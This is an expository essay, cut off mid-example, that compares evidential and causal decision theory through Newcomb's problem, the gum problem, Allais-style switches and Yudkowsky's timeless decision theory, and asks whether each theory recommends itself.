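# From evidential and causal decision theory to timeless decision theory: the search for a decision theory that recommends itself

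## Evidential and causal decision theory, and the problems that divide them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when she is uncertain what each option will lead to. Philosophers, economists and statisticians share most of its methods, and they seldom disagree about how to apply them to everyday choices. Since 1969, however, philosophers have argued over a set of unusual problems in which two versions of the theory recommend different acts. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act for which you would expect the best outcome if you learned that you had chosen it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act that you expect to cause the best outcome.

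Choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, so it can be evaluated by either evidential or causal decision theory. A theory may then imply that an agent who follows it should follow a different one. Explaining how this happens requires an exact statement of both theories, as well as the two problems that philosophers have most often used to contrast them.

### One formula, two probabilities

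Decision theorists describe an agent by her credences and utilities. Her credences are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that obey the laws of probability, and her utilities measure how much she values each possible outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the act. Yudkowsky (2010) illustrates this with ice cream in *Timeless Decision Theory*, which proposes a rival to both evidential and causal decision theory. Someone who assigns a utility of 5 to vanilla, 10 to chocolate and 0 to nothing would give up a 90% chance of vanilla (worth 4.5) for a 50% chance of chocolate (worth 5).

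The dispute is over the words "given the act". Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes expected utility with a gap where the disputed probability goes. In slightly simplified notation:

EU(a) = Σ P(o : a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, the sum runs over every possible outcome o, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and P(o : a) is only a placeholder. The two theories fill it differently:

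EDT: P(o : a) = P(o | a)

CDT: P(o : a) = P(o | do(a))

The first is ordinary conditional probability, the agent's credence that o and a are both true divided by her credence that a is true. It is how likely she would think o if she learned that she had done a. The version of expected utility that uses this probability comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The second is the probability that o would come about if something made her do a, whatever her reasons.

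What an act is evidence for can differ a good deal from what it would cause. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine a rational person who must pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you hear that she took the $1, you will suspect that she had a reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had taken the $1 in her actual circumstances, she would have been poorer.

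The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes with graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In an example that Yudkowsky borrows from Pearl, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, rain and sprinkler each affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Seeing a wet sidewalk should make you more confident that it is raining, but pouring a bucket of water on the sidewalk should not. Pearl models the bucket as an intervention by cutting the arrows that lead into "wet", setting that variable by hand, and recomputing only the variables downstream. The sidewalk becomes slippery, but the probability of rain does not change. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair 2013) describes EDT and CDT as the same calculation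 on such a graph. Both condition on the agent's act, but CDT first cuts the arrows that lead into it.

CDT's founders wrote the second probability without using graphs. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, use the probability of the counterfactual "if I were to do a, then o would happen", because they think a person with a major decision to make should ask what would happen if she performed each act. This works only if there is always a fact about what would happen. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives a case where it fails. Someone offers you a $1 bet on an unflipped coin for $100. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" both get probability zero, and the formula values this terrible bet at zero, no worse than turning it down.

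David Lewis avoided the trouble with a more general formula. His agent spreads her credence over "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things she cares about depend on what she does, and then computes

EU(a) = Σ P(K) × V(a and K)

where K is a dependency hypothesis and V(a and K) is the value of doing a if K is true. The weights P(K) are the same for every act, and this is what makes the theory causal: the agent may not treat her own choice as evidence about which K she lives under. Brian Skyrms used the same formula but took each K to describe the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence. James Joyce, following Jordan Howard Sobel, used a technique with the name "imaging", which moves the agent's credence in each possible world to the worlds that might have come about had she done a. Gallow proves that all these versions assign the same values under certain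 assumptions, mainly that there is a fact about what outcome, or at least what chance of each outcome, every act would bring. Nothing below turns on the differences. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that any version of CDT gives the same verdict on Newcomb's problem so long as it treats the agent's act as causally independent of the prediction.

EDT and CDT also agree most of the time. If an act is correlated with other things only because it causes them, then cutting the arrows into the act changes nothing, and P(o | a) equals P(o | do(a)). The two theories can disagree only when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

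### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The being has already made its prediction and gone away. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both.

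| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and that utility equals dollars. An evidential agent bases her probabilities on these rates. She assigns a 90% chance to the opaque box being full if she takes only that box, and a 10% chance if she takes both.

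One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing has a much higher evidential value, so she takes one box. With these prizes, it has the higher value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Yudkowsky and Soares note that conditional probability is undefined when the act being conditioned on has probability zero. An agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes therefore cannot evaluate taking only one, so the calculation assumes that she is not certain.

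An agent who follows causal decision theory needs the causal graph to evaluate her acts. In this graph, her frame of mind before the game influences both her act and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the box. No arrow runs from the act to the box. Intervening on the act cuts its link to her earlier frame of mind, so the probability that the box is full has the same value, p, whatever she does.

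One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in expectation for every value of p, because Lewis's two dependency hypotheses, "the box is full" and "the box is empty", have the same probabilities in both calculations. The causal agent therefore does not need to settle on a value for p. She will take both boxes even if she is nearly sure that the box is empty, since she knows how she reasons and the predictor presumably knew it too.

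The dominance argument reaches the same conclusion without any probabilities. It relies on the principle that if one act is better than another in every possible state of the world, you should choose it. Taking both boxes gets you more whether the opaque box is full or empty. Yudkowsky sharpens the argument by supposing that the opaque box has no back, so that a friend on the far side can see what is in it. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she would presumably like you to take the extra thousand.

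Dominance reasoning is not always safe, though. A student might tell herself that she will either pass tomorrow's exam or fail it, and that in either case she would rather have spent the evening at the cinema. The argument is bad because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. So the principle must be restricted to states that are independent of the act, and we have to specify the kind of independence. Many of the readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the puzzle took it to be probabilistic independence. The dominance argument for taking both boxes then fails, because the million is far more likely to be in the box if you take only one. Nozick had suggested causal independence instead, which lets the argument go through, since nothing you do now can change what is in the box. He had opened his paper with a clash between expected utility and dominance. Yudkowsky observes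 that once Nozick had separated the two kinds of independence, it became a clash between two kinds of expected utility, and most later writers have treated it that way.

In Newcomb's problem, evidential agents usually leave with a million dollars and causal agents with a thousand. Defenders of the two theories dispute whether this counts against causal decision theory. The argument that it does is known as the "why ain't you rich" argument.

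### Solomon's problem

Nozick's paper also contained cases that make trouble for evidential decision theory. Philosophers now call them versions of Solomon's problem, after Gibbard and Harper's story about King Solomon, who wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that kings who do this often face revolts, but also that sending for the woman does not cause them. Some kings have a sneaky and ignoble bearing, which provokes their subjects, and these are also the kings who send for other men's wives. In a more familiar version, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion or a gene causes both. Yudkowsky sensibly replaces smoking with chewing gum, because readers know that smoking does cause cancer and have trouble setting this aside.

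In his version people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who do not. Researchers then find a gene, CGTA, that makes its carriers prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. The gum itself helps, because it kills the bacteria responsible. These are the death rates:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

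Chewing is safer in both rows. Yudkowsky also gives overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for everyone else, but these are inconsistent with the table. Chewers die at a rate of either 89% or 8%, so their overall rate cannot reach 90%, and the overall rate for abstainers cannot be below 11%. The story still works if we instead assume that 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers carry the gene.

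P(death | chew) = 0.95 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.08 ≈ 0.85

P(death | abstain) = 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.11 ≈ 0.15

Suppose the agent cares only about staying alive. By the evidential calculation, abstaining from the gum cuts her probability of death from about 85% to about 15%, so she abstains. All of this apparent benefit arises because abstaining lowers her credence that she has the gene. With that credence held fixed, abstaining would only raise her risk.

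A causal agent cuts the arrow that runs from the gene to the gum and uses one probability of having the gene in both lines. If half the population carries it and she has no other information about herself, the figures are:

P(death | do(chew)) = 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.485

P(death | do(abstain)) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.55

So she chews. The size of the advantage depends on the starting probability, but chewing is always better by 3 to 10 percentage points, which is the dominance argument again.

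Most people find the causal answer plainly correct here. As Yudkowsky says, a friend who heard that you had started chewing gum would have reason to be alarmed, but the gum would still be doing you good. Altair gives a parallel case in which a parasite causes both a fondness for cats and a serious illness. The evidential agent allows herself to be fond of cats only if the pleasure, divided by the harm from the illness, exceeds the difference in illness rates between people who adore cats and people who do not. Altair's point is that she has any such condition at all, when the causal agent has none. Some evidential theorists reply with the "tickle defence", which holds that the agent feels her craving for gum before she decides, so she learns nothing more about her genes from the decision.

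### Nozick's question

The two problems look very much alike. In each, something in the past has settled whether you get the large prize, which is a million dollars in one case and a healthy throat in the other. Your act is a sign of what was settled but has no influence over it. You can also take or refuse a smaller benefit that is certain. EDT recommends refusing it in both problems and CDT recommends taking it in both, but many people would take one box and chew the gum, refusing the smaller benefit in the first problem and taking it in the second.

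In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes at length, Nozick asks one-boxers what difference between the cases could justify ignoring dominance in Newcomb's problem and following it in the others. Two-boxers have mostly answered that there is none, and that the cases feel different only because of how people tell them. Gibbard and Harper remark in passing that Newcomb's problem "has the same structure as the case of Solomon". Nozick was a two-boxer himself, but he did not think this settled the matter. He argued that if you use a clear case to press someone to a conclusion about an unclear one, and she cannot find the difference between them, you should still explain to her why one is clear and the other is not.

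In 1993 he tried an answer based on the stakes, suggesting that a sensible person might give some weight to both evidential and causal expected utility. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% predictor, evidential expected utility favors one-boxing by $799,000 and causal expected utility favors two-boxing by $1,000, so even a very small evidential weight is enough to recommend one-boxing. The difference is smaller in the gum problem. With the figures above, the evidential calculation favors not chewing by about 70 percentage points of survival, and the causal calculation favors chewing by 6.5. Any evidential weight between roughly 0.13% and 8.5% therefore recommends both one-boxing and chewing gum.

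Yudkowsky objects that one can build a case with the structure of the gum problem and exactly the payoffs and probabilities of Newcomb's, so no weighting can treat the two cases differently. He put such a pair of cases to four friends who had not met Newcomb's problem before. Three of them, one after briefly changing his mind, took one box in the first and the causally better option in the second. The sample is small, but neither EDT, nor CDT, nor any fixed average of the two can produce that combination of answers.

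## What it means for a decision theory to recommend itself

Three of Yudkowsky's four friends gave answers that fit neither theory, but a defender of EDT or CDT can say that those friends were mistaken. A criticism that relies on the theory's own standard is harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent who follows a theory could choose which decision theory to have from now on. If her current theory permits her to keep it, it is self-recommending. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, calls a theory that fails this test "self-undermining".

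### The test as a procedure

Let T be the theory under test. The procedure is as follows:

1. Describe an agent who uses T, including her credences and utilities.
2. List the decision rules she could adopt, with T among them.
3. List the decision problems she might face afterwards, and her credence that she will face each one.
4. Work out what each rule would have her do in each problem, and what she would get.
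5. Use T to calculate the expected utility of having each rule. T passes if no other rule scores higher.

Pettigrew calls this a "meta decision problem". Its states specify which ordinary problem the agent will face and everything else that affects her payoff, such as how she breaks ties when a rule permits more than one act.

One of his examples shows how the calculation goes. A patient has one of two illnesses, and she is 40% confident that it is the first. These are the utilities of the two treatments:

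| | Illness 1 | Illness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 |

The expected utility of Medicine 1 is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4, and that of Medicine 2 is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so an expected utility maximizer takes Medicine 2. Someone who follows a rival rule, maximin, chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. They take Medicine 1, which never leaves the patient with a utility of less than 3.

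Suppose she knows she will face this choice tomorrow and must choose a rule today. If she maximizes expected utility, she values that rule at 6 and maximin at 5.4. If she uses maximin, she sees that expected utility maximization could leave her with 0, while maximin guarantees her at least 3. So each rule recommends itself, even though the two lead to opposite choices about the medicine. Passing the test therefore cannot show that a theory is correct.

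EDT and CDT agree about the medicines, because taking one is not evidence about which illness the patient has. Pettigrew assumes this kind of independence throughout, so his result that expected utility theory recommends itself does not cover EDT or CDT when acts are evidence about the state of the world.

The verdict also depends on when the agent chooses her rule. A causal agent who chooses before Newcomb's predictor examines her expects that adopting a one-boxing rule would cause the predictor to fill the box, but if she chooses after the predictor has left, she expects no such effect. The verdict also depends on which rules are on the list. T passes trivially if it is the only one, and adding rules can only make passing harder. T fails if the agent prefers even one other rule to it. As Yudkowsky points out, she may like some third rule better still, so we can prove that a theory fails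 without learning what its followers would adopt instead. The decisions the agent expects to face matter too, since a theory might pass for someone who expects to choose only between medicines and fail for someone who expects to meet predictors.

### From Skyrms to reflective consistency

Brian Skyrms described the test in 1982, in a passage that Meacham quotes. He used "world" for a whole series of choices that an agent will face, and "world decision problem" for the question of which theory she should use to make them. He observed that a rule might recommend a conflicting rule in some worlds, and that in others it would be "self-recommending".

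Meacham makes this more precise. He defines a decision problem as an agent's utilities, current credences and available acts. A "comprehensive strategy" assigns one available act to every decision problem. A "perspective" consists of the credences and utilities used to evaluate these strategies. A decision rule is self-recommending from a perspective if the strategies that describe its followers' choices are among those it ranks highest from that perspective.

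We should not expect a good rule to pass from every perspective. Meacham gives three examples, using EDT, in which failure says nothing against the theory:

- An agent knows that a coin landed heads, and also knows that she will have forgotten this by the time she can bet on it. She would rather be someone who always bets on heads than someone who follows EDT with the poor credences she will have later.
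- An agent who now values only the happiness of sentient beings expects to end up valuing only money. By her present values, a life spent promoting happiness is better than the life of an evidential agent who will turn to collecting money.
- An alcoholic likes the atmosphere at her local bar but believes that she would drink if she went. EDT tells her to stay at home, yet it ranks the strategy of going and not drinking above the strategy of staying away.

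Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update their credences by conditionalization (the standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence), expect to keep the same utilities, and are almost certain that they will follow the rule they choose. Even for these agents, he finds problems in which EDT does not recommend itself and others in which CDT does not.

In 2010, the year Meacham's paper appeared, Yudkowsky discussed much the same property under the name "reflective consistency". A decision algorithm is reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. His main example is an artificial intelligence that can rewrite its own source code, but he also includes people deciding which philosophy of decision to accept. Someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem and regrets being a two-boxer is reflectively inconsistent, even if she can do nothing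 about it. Yudkowsky says he has never seen a formal framework for computing the expected utility of one abstract algorithm relative to another. He can demonstrate reflective inconsistency only in particular problems, by working out what each algorithm would do and what would follow.

The two definitions differ in what counts as a rule. Meacham's strategies specify only which acts the agent performs, while Yudkowsky's algorithms include the reasoning that leads to those acts. Two algorithms may produce the same acts through different reasoning, which makes no difference to the agent unless somebody rewards or punishes her for how she reasons.

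### Dynamic consistency and the Allais switch

Reflective consistency generalizes an older idea from economics. An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes to act and she has no new information, she chooses what she would earlier have bound herself to do. Yudkowsky shows how someone can fail to do this with a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first, you choose between two gambles:

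- A pays $2,500 with probability 33/34, and otherwise nothing.
- B pays $2,400 for certain.

The second pair offers lower probabilities of the same prizes:

- C pays $2,500 with probability 33/100, and otherwise nothing.
- D pays $2,400 with probability 34/100, and otherwise nothing.

Many people prefer B to A and C to D. But C is just a 34% chance of playing A, and D is a 34% chance of playing B. No assignment of utilities to money can justify both preferences. Set the utility of receiving nothing at 0. Preferring B to A then means that

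U($2,400) > 33/34 × U($2,500)

and multiplying both sides by 34/100 gives

0.34 × U($2,400) > 0.33 × U($2,500)

which says that D is better than C.

An agent with both preferences will pay to undo a choice she paid to make. At noon, Yudkowsky rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends with no prize if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, at 12:05, he looks at a switch. If it is set to Y, he pays her $2,400. If it is set to X, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays her $2,500 unless it shows 34. The switch starts at Y. Before noon she is in effect choosing between C and D, so she pays a penny to move the switch to X. If the game continues after the first roll, she is choosing between A and B, so she pays another penny to move it back to Y and has spent two cents for no change in the switch.

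She has since learned that the die showed 34 or less, but this doesn't bear on which setting she would want if the game continued, because the setting only ever mattered in that case. She could already have asked herself the same question before noon.

This agent is also reflectively inconsistent. In the morning she wants a rule that would have her leave the switch at X after the die is rolled, and she knows that her own rule will not. Yudkowsky argues that every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because such an agent wishes that her later self would choose differently. The reverse does not hold, because an agent may want a different algorithm even when her preferences at different times do not conflict, as the Alphabetical Box will show.

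### Why the outcomes define time-invariance

Paying to bind yourself is not always a sign of inconsistency. The philosopher Edward McClennen gives an example with two players, Row and Column. Row moves first, and each cell gives Row's payoff followed by Column's:

| | Column plays not-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays not-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better with U whatever Row does. Row can see this, so she plays D and each gets 2. If Column could visibly commit to not-U, Row would play not-D, and Column would get 3. Column could sensibly give up 0.2 for a device that made this commitment, leaving a payoff of 2.8. Column's preferences stay the same throughout. The commitment helps because Row responds to it. If Column chose not-U after Row had played D, Column would get 1.

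Yudkowsky distinguishes this case from the Allais switch by a property he calls time-invariance. A problem is time-invariant if the outcome of an act performed at a given time does not depend on when the agent decided to perform it. The Allais switch is time-invariant because the payout depends on the dice and the position of the switch at 12:05. The game between Row and Column is not time-invariant if Row can see only decisions that Column makes early and in public. We have no right to criticize an agent for paying to decide early in a problem that is not time-invariant.

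By this definition, Newcomb's problem is time-invariant if the predictor reads undecided people as accurately as people who have already committed themselves, because both kinds of one-boxer then find the million. A causal theorist will object that the two decisions still differ, because a commitment made before the prediction causes the box to be full and a decision made afterwards does not. Yudkowsky replies that an evidential theorist could object similarly whenever the same decision is better news at one time than at another. He thinks we should reject both objections, since agents make decisions for the sake of outcomes.

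He also derives his definition from reflective consistency. Suppose an agent would decide at 7am to perform one act at 9am, but would decide at 8am to perform another, having learned nothing in between. She values the outcomes of the two acts differently, and neither outcome depends on when she settles on the act. If she considered the whole problem at 6am, she would prefer an algorithm that chooses the act with the better outcome at both 7am and 8am. Her own algorithm doesn't do this, so she would want a different one. If we defined time-invariance by news or by causal relations instead, dynamic and reflective consistency would not be linked in this way.

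The argument is valid, but it has less force against causal decision theory than it may seem to. It makes the charge of dynamic inconsistency depend on the charge of reflective inconsistency, so the two are not separate pieces of evidence. If a causal theorist admits that she would want a different rule in advance and sees nothing wrong with that, the argument gives her no further reason to worry.

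### Passing for trivial reasons

Some agents approve of their own decision rule for reasons unrelated to its merits. Suppose an agent always takes the option that comes first in alphabetical order. Given a list of decision theories, she chooses "alphabetical", which comes before "causal", "evidential" and "timeless". Yudkowsky remarks in a footnote that she would be wise to pick another philosophy, but that no decision theory comes earlier in the alphabet. She is therefore consistent under reflection, as long as no theory with an earlier name is added to the list. Pettigrew mentions an even easier way to pass this test, which is to adopt the theory that every available option is permissible.

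A second kind of agent passes because she places enormous value on her own way of thinking. A causal agent who is proud of her clear reasoning, for example, could adopt a one-boxing rule before Newcomb's predictor examines her and expect to gain $999,000 if the predictor is reliable. If she values being a causal reasoner at more than that, she will keep her rule without regret. Yudkowsky calls her reflectively consistent "but only trivially so", since an agent could protect any rule in this way, however badly it served her other aims.

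To rule out this kind of self-endorsement, we have to assume that the agent values a decision rule only for what it gets her. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine an agent driven purely by greed. For readers who find that unrealistic, he suggests that the opaque box might contain a cure for your daughter's cancer, so that you care more about the outcome than about how you reached it. This assumption doesn't address the alphabetizer, who never considered outcomes. A theory therefore needs some support besides the fact that it recommends itself.

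### The Alphabetical Box

Failing the test can be just as uninformative. In Yudkowsky's example, a superintelligence offers you box A, which contains $1,000, and box B, which contains $2,000. It will kill your daughter unless you choose by alphabetical order. Taking box A because you have worked out that this will save her won't work, because the superintelligence can read your thoughts and demands that you choose without considering the consequences.

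A human being might be unable to comply, but an artificial intelligence with access to its own code could add an exception to its rule of maximizing expected utility. If it faced a choice between two labeled boxes between 7am and 8am on July 3, 2109, it would take the alphabetically first one without calculating anything. An expected utility maximizer who loves her daughter would make this change if she could, so she is reflectively inconsistent. Yudkowsky does not think this reflects badly on maximizing expected utility. He would think less of an algorithm that refused to modify itself in circumstances this desperate.

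The same trick works against any rule that an agent values only for its results. Someone could offer a million dollars to everyone who does not use that rule, and an agent who heard about the offer in time would want to use a different one. So no such rule can recommend itself in every conceivable problem. We have to restrict the test to problems in which bad results come from the agent's decisions.

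Yudkowsky first sets aside bad luck. Somebody wins the lottery every week, but the winner was still unwise to buy a ticket. He therefore requires that an agent systematically do worse than others and that she foresee this. These conditions are still too weak, as the gum problem shows. A causal agent with the gene CGTA chews gum and faces an 89% chance of dying from an abscess, while someone who lacks the gene and abstains faces an 11% chance. She can predict this difference, and it will persist over any number of cases. She wishes she had different genes, but she has no reason to want a different decision algorithm, since abstaining would raise her own risk to 99%.

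### Action-determined and decision-determined problems

Yudkowsky restricts which facts about an agent a problem can use to set her outcome. He thinks of each problem as having a mechanism, a series of steps that determines what every agent receives. These steps may involve chance and may change the world.

In an action-determined problem, the mechanism uses no facts about the agent except the acts she has already performed. In a decision-determined problem, the mechanism may also use her decision-type, meaning the choice she would in fact make, before she makes it. It cannot use anything else about her, such as her genes, her name or the reasoning behind her choice. She must also actually face the decision at some point in the problem. This excludes a predictor who rewards her for what she would have done in a situation that never arises.

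Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, because we can replace "she took both boxes" with "she is the type of agent who takes both boxes in this problem". The reverse is not true. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision-type affects the outcome twice, first when the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and again when she chooses. The problem is not action-determined because the prediction comes before the act. She cannot fool the predictor by resolving to take one box and then taking both, because her decision-type is whatever she ends up doing.

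It can be tempting to identify a decision-determined problem by looking at what happened to people who faced it. Yudkowsky's vaccine example shows why this fails. Two vaccines, A and B, make people ill for different lengths of time depending on their genotype:

| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype G-A | One week | One month |
| Genotype G-B | One week | One day |

Suppose that, by coincidence, everyone who has ever taken vaccine B had genotype G-A. The records would show that everyone who chose A was ill for a week and everyone who chose B was ill for a month. The problem is not decision-determined, because the outcome also depends on genotype, even though the records make it look as if only the choice of vaccine matters. If everyone knows the facts, people with genotype G-B are foolish to take vaccine A, while people with genotype G-A are right to take it, even though both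 groups make the same choice and get the same result.

Records of outcomes can also make a decision-determined problem look as if it isn't one. If Newcomb's predictor is right 90% of the time, some one-boxers will leave with a million dollars and others with nothing. The problem is still decision-determined, because all one-boxers have the same chance of each outcome.

Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem does not meet the definition, because the payoff depends on how you decide as well as on what you choose. In a footnote, he specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to decide by flipping a coin. Someone who takes one box because of a coin flip therefore gets nothing, while someone who reaches the same choice by reasoning gets a million dollars. Yudkowsky removes this complication by assuming that you have no coin, or that the predictor can also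 foresee how the coin will land.

| Problem | Facts about the agent that affect the outcome | Action-determined | Decision-determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allais switch | How she sets the switch | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem without the coin rule | What she will choose | No | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem with the coin rule | What she will choose, and whether she uses a coin | No | No |
| Gum problem | Whether she chews, and her genes | No | No |
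| Vaccines | Which vaccine she takes, and her genotype | No | No |
| Alphabetical Box | Which box she takes, and how she reasons | No | No |

As the table shows, the restriction is severe. It excludes the Alphabetical Box, as Yudkowsky intended, but also ordinary medical choices in which the best treatment depends on the patient's body. A complete decision theory must still recommend an option in those cases. The restriction only identifies a class of problems in which we can blame an agent's poor results on her choices. Some causal theorists would narrow that class further and count only action-determined problems as fair.

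### Gloria

Yudkowsky next describes an agent, Gloria, who does as well as anyone can on decision-determined problems. He stipulates that she knows the mechanism of any such problem she faces. She lists the possible decision-types, works out the expected utility of being each type, and picks the type with the highest, breaking ties alphabetically. She then makes the choices an agent of that type would make.

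We can write the value of being type d as

V(d) = Σ P(o for type d) × U(o)

where P(o for type d) is the chance that the mechanism gives outcome o to an agent of type d. In a decision-determined problem, these chances are the same for all agents of that type. Any rival of Gloria's must have some decision-type or other, and the rival's expected utility is the value of that type. Gloria has chosen a type with the highest value, so no rival can expect to do better by her utilities. A rival may still beat her on a single occasion by luck, as a two-boxer does when a 90% predictor gets her wrong.

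In Newcomb's problem with such a predictor, the value of being a one-boxer is $900,000 and the value of being a two-boxer is $101,000, so Gloria takes one box. The evidential agent calculated the same figures, but Gloria interprets them as facts about how the mechanism treats each type of agent. She does not need to believe that her act will put money in the box. She could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem and compares decision-types, with no beliefs about boxes. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent named Randy who watches her and wrongly concludes that she must believe her act will put money in the box, since he would take one box only if he believed this.

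Gloria passes the self-recommendation test on these problems. Any rule she might adopt would give her some decision-type, and she already has one of the best. She is also dynamically consistent, because every decision-determined problem is time-invariant. If an agent's outcome depended on when she made up her mind, it would depend on something other than her decision-type, and the problem would not be decision-determined.

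A similar argument explains why causal decision theory does well on action-determined problems. In these problems, being the type of agent who performs an act affects the outcome only through the act. The expected utility of causing yourself to perform the act therefore equals the value of being that type. A causal agent and Gloria do the same calculation and, apart from ties, make the same choice.

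Yudkowsky thinks that both agents succeed because of what he calls "determinative symmetry", which means that everything that depends on the agent's choice, so far as she knows, also influences that choice. He illustrates what happens without it by giving Randy two buttons. The brown one pays $1,000, and the orange one pays $10,000 but cancels a $1,000,000 deposit due in his account on Wednesday. If Randy knows about the deposit but ignores it when deciding, he will press the orange button and lose far more than he gains. Yudkowsky thinks a causal agent in Newcomb's problem makes the same kind of mistake, because she knows that the prediction depends on what sort of choice she makes but does not let this affect her choice.

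A causal agent can be outperformed on an action-determined problem, contrary to Yudkowsky's claim that no agent of any kind can do this. Meacham gives the example of Satan's Apple, taken from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her, for a total of 1, but if she accepts infinitely many of them she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Eve regards each choice as independent of the others. Taking the next piece is always a gain, because no single piece can make the difference between a finite and an infinite number. So she takes them all and ends up with −9, when a rule of accepting only the first hundred pieces would have given her almost 1. The problem is action-determined because the outcome depends only on which pieces she takes, yet a causal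 agent would prefer to have the other rule.

Gloria also has no best decision-type to pick, because however many pieces she plans to accept, she could do slightly better by planning to accept one more. She could settle for a plan close enough to the limit, but her definition does not require this. The difficulty disappears when the number of offers is finite. A causal agent who remembers her earlier choices and keeps the same utilities can then find the best sequence by working backwards from the last offer.

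Even without infinite sequences, Gloria is not yet a decision theory. Yudkowsky has stipulated that she knows how each decision-type leads to its outcomes, but he has not said how an agent could work this out from what she knows about the world. He also has not said what Gloria should do when her genes also affect the outcome. He wants a general theory that agrees with Gloria on decision-determined problems and also applies to other problems.

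## Does evidential decision theory recommend itself?

Evidential decision theory recommends itself in the standard version of Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent who can choose her decision rule before the predictor examines her wants to be a one-boxer, for the same reason that she later takes one box. If the predictor is 90% accurate, she expects $900,000 from one-boxing and $101,000 from two-boxing. A device that bound her to one-boxing would be worth nothing to her. She also doesn't care whether she picks her rule before or after the predictor has left, because learning that she is a one-boxer is equally good news at either time.

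In other problems, she would pay in advance to stop herself from following EDT. Three of these problems are well known, and EDT does not go wrong for the same reason in all three.

### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky gave his four friends a companion problem called Newcomb's Soda. You will drink one of two sodas in a double-blind trial and then choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Chocolate Soda gives people a strong desire for chocolate ice cream, and Vanilla Soda gives them a strong desire for vanilla. You cannot detect this desire by introspection and can only infer it from the ice cream you pick. After the trial, everyone who drank Chocolate Soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who ate vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Each soda goes to half the subjects. So far, 90% of the people who ate chocolate had drunk Chocolate Soda, and 90% of the people who ate vanilla had drunk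 Vanilla Soda.

This is Solomon's problem with a soda in place of the gene. The change is useful because you can make plans before you drink a soda, but not before you receive your genes. Suppose an evidential agent can bind herself to a flavor before the trial begins. Her decision is no evidence about which soda she will get, so she gives Chocolate Soda a probability of 50% either way:

Bind to vanilla: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

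Bind to chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

She therefore prefers to bind herself to vanilla. If she has no way of doing this, she drinks her soda and goes to the ice cream counter, where her choice is now evidence about what she drank:

Eat chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Eat vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

So she eats chocolate, although earlier that day she would have paid up to $1,000 for a guarantee that she would eat vanilla. Nothing she has learned since then explains the change. She always knew that she would drink one of the sodas, and she still can't tell which one she drank. The payments don't depend on when she decides, so the problem is time-invariant by Yudkowsky's definition, and she is dynamically inconsistent. Causal and timeless agents eat vanilla whether they decide early or late.

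### Evidential blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a way to take money from an evidential agent. Their agent is an artificial intelligence that plays the stock market. It has heard rumors about the head of a company it has invested in, and it assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is known for her honesty has the agent's source code and can predict perfectly how it will respond to a message. She finds out whether there is a scandal. She then sends her message in just two cases:

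- There is no scandal, and she predicts that the agent will pay her $100 million when it gets the message.
- There is a scandal, and she predicts that the agent will not pay.

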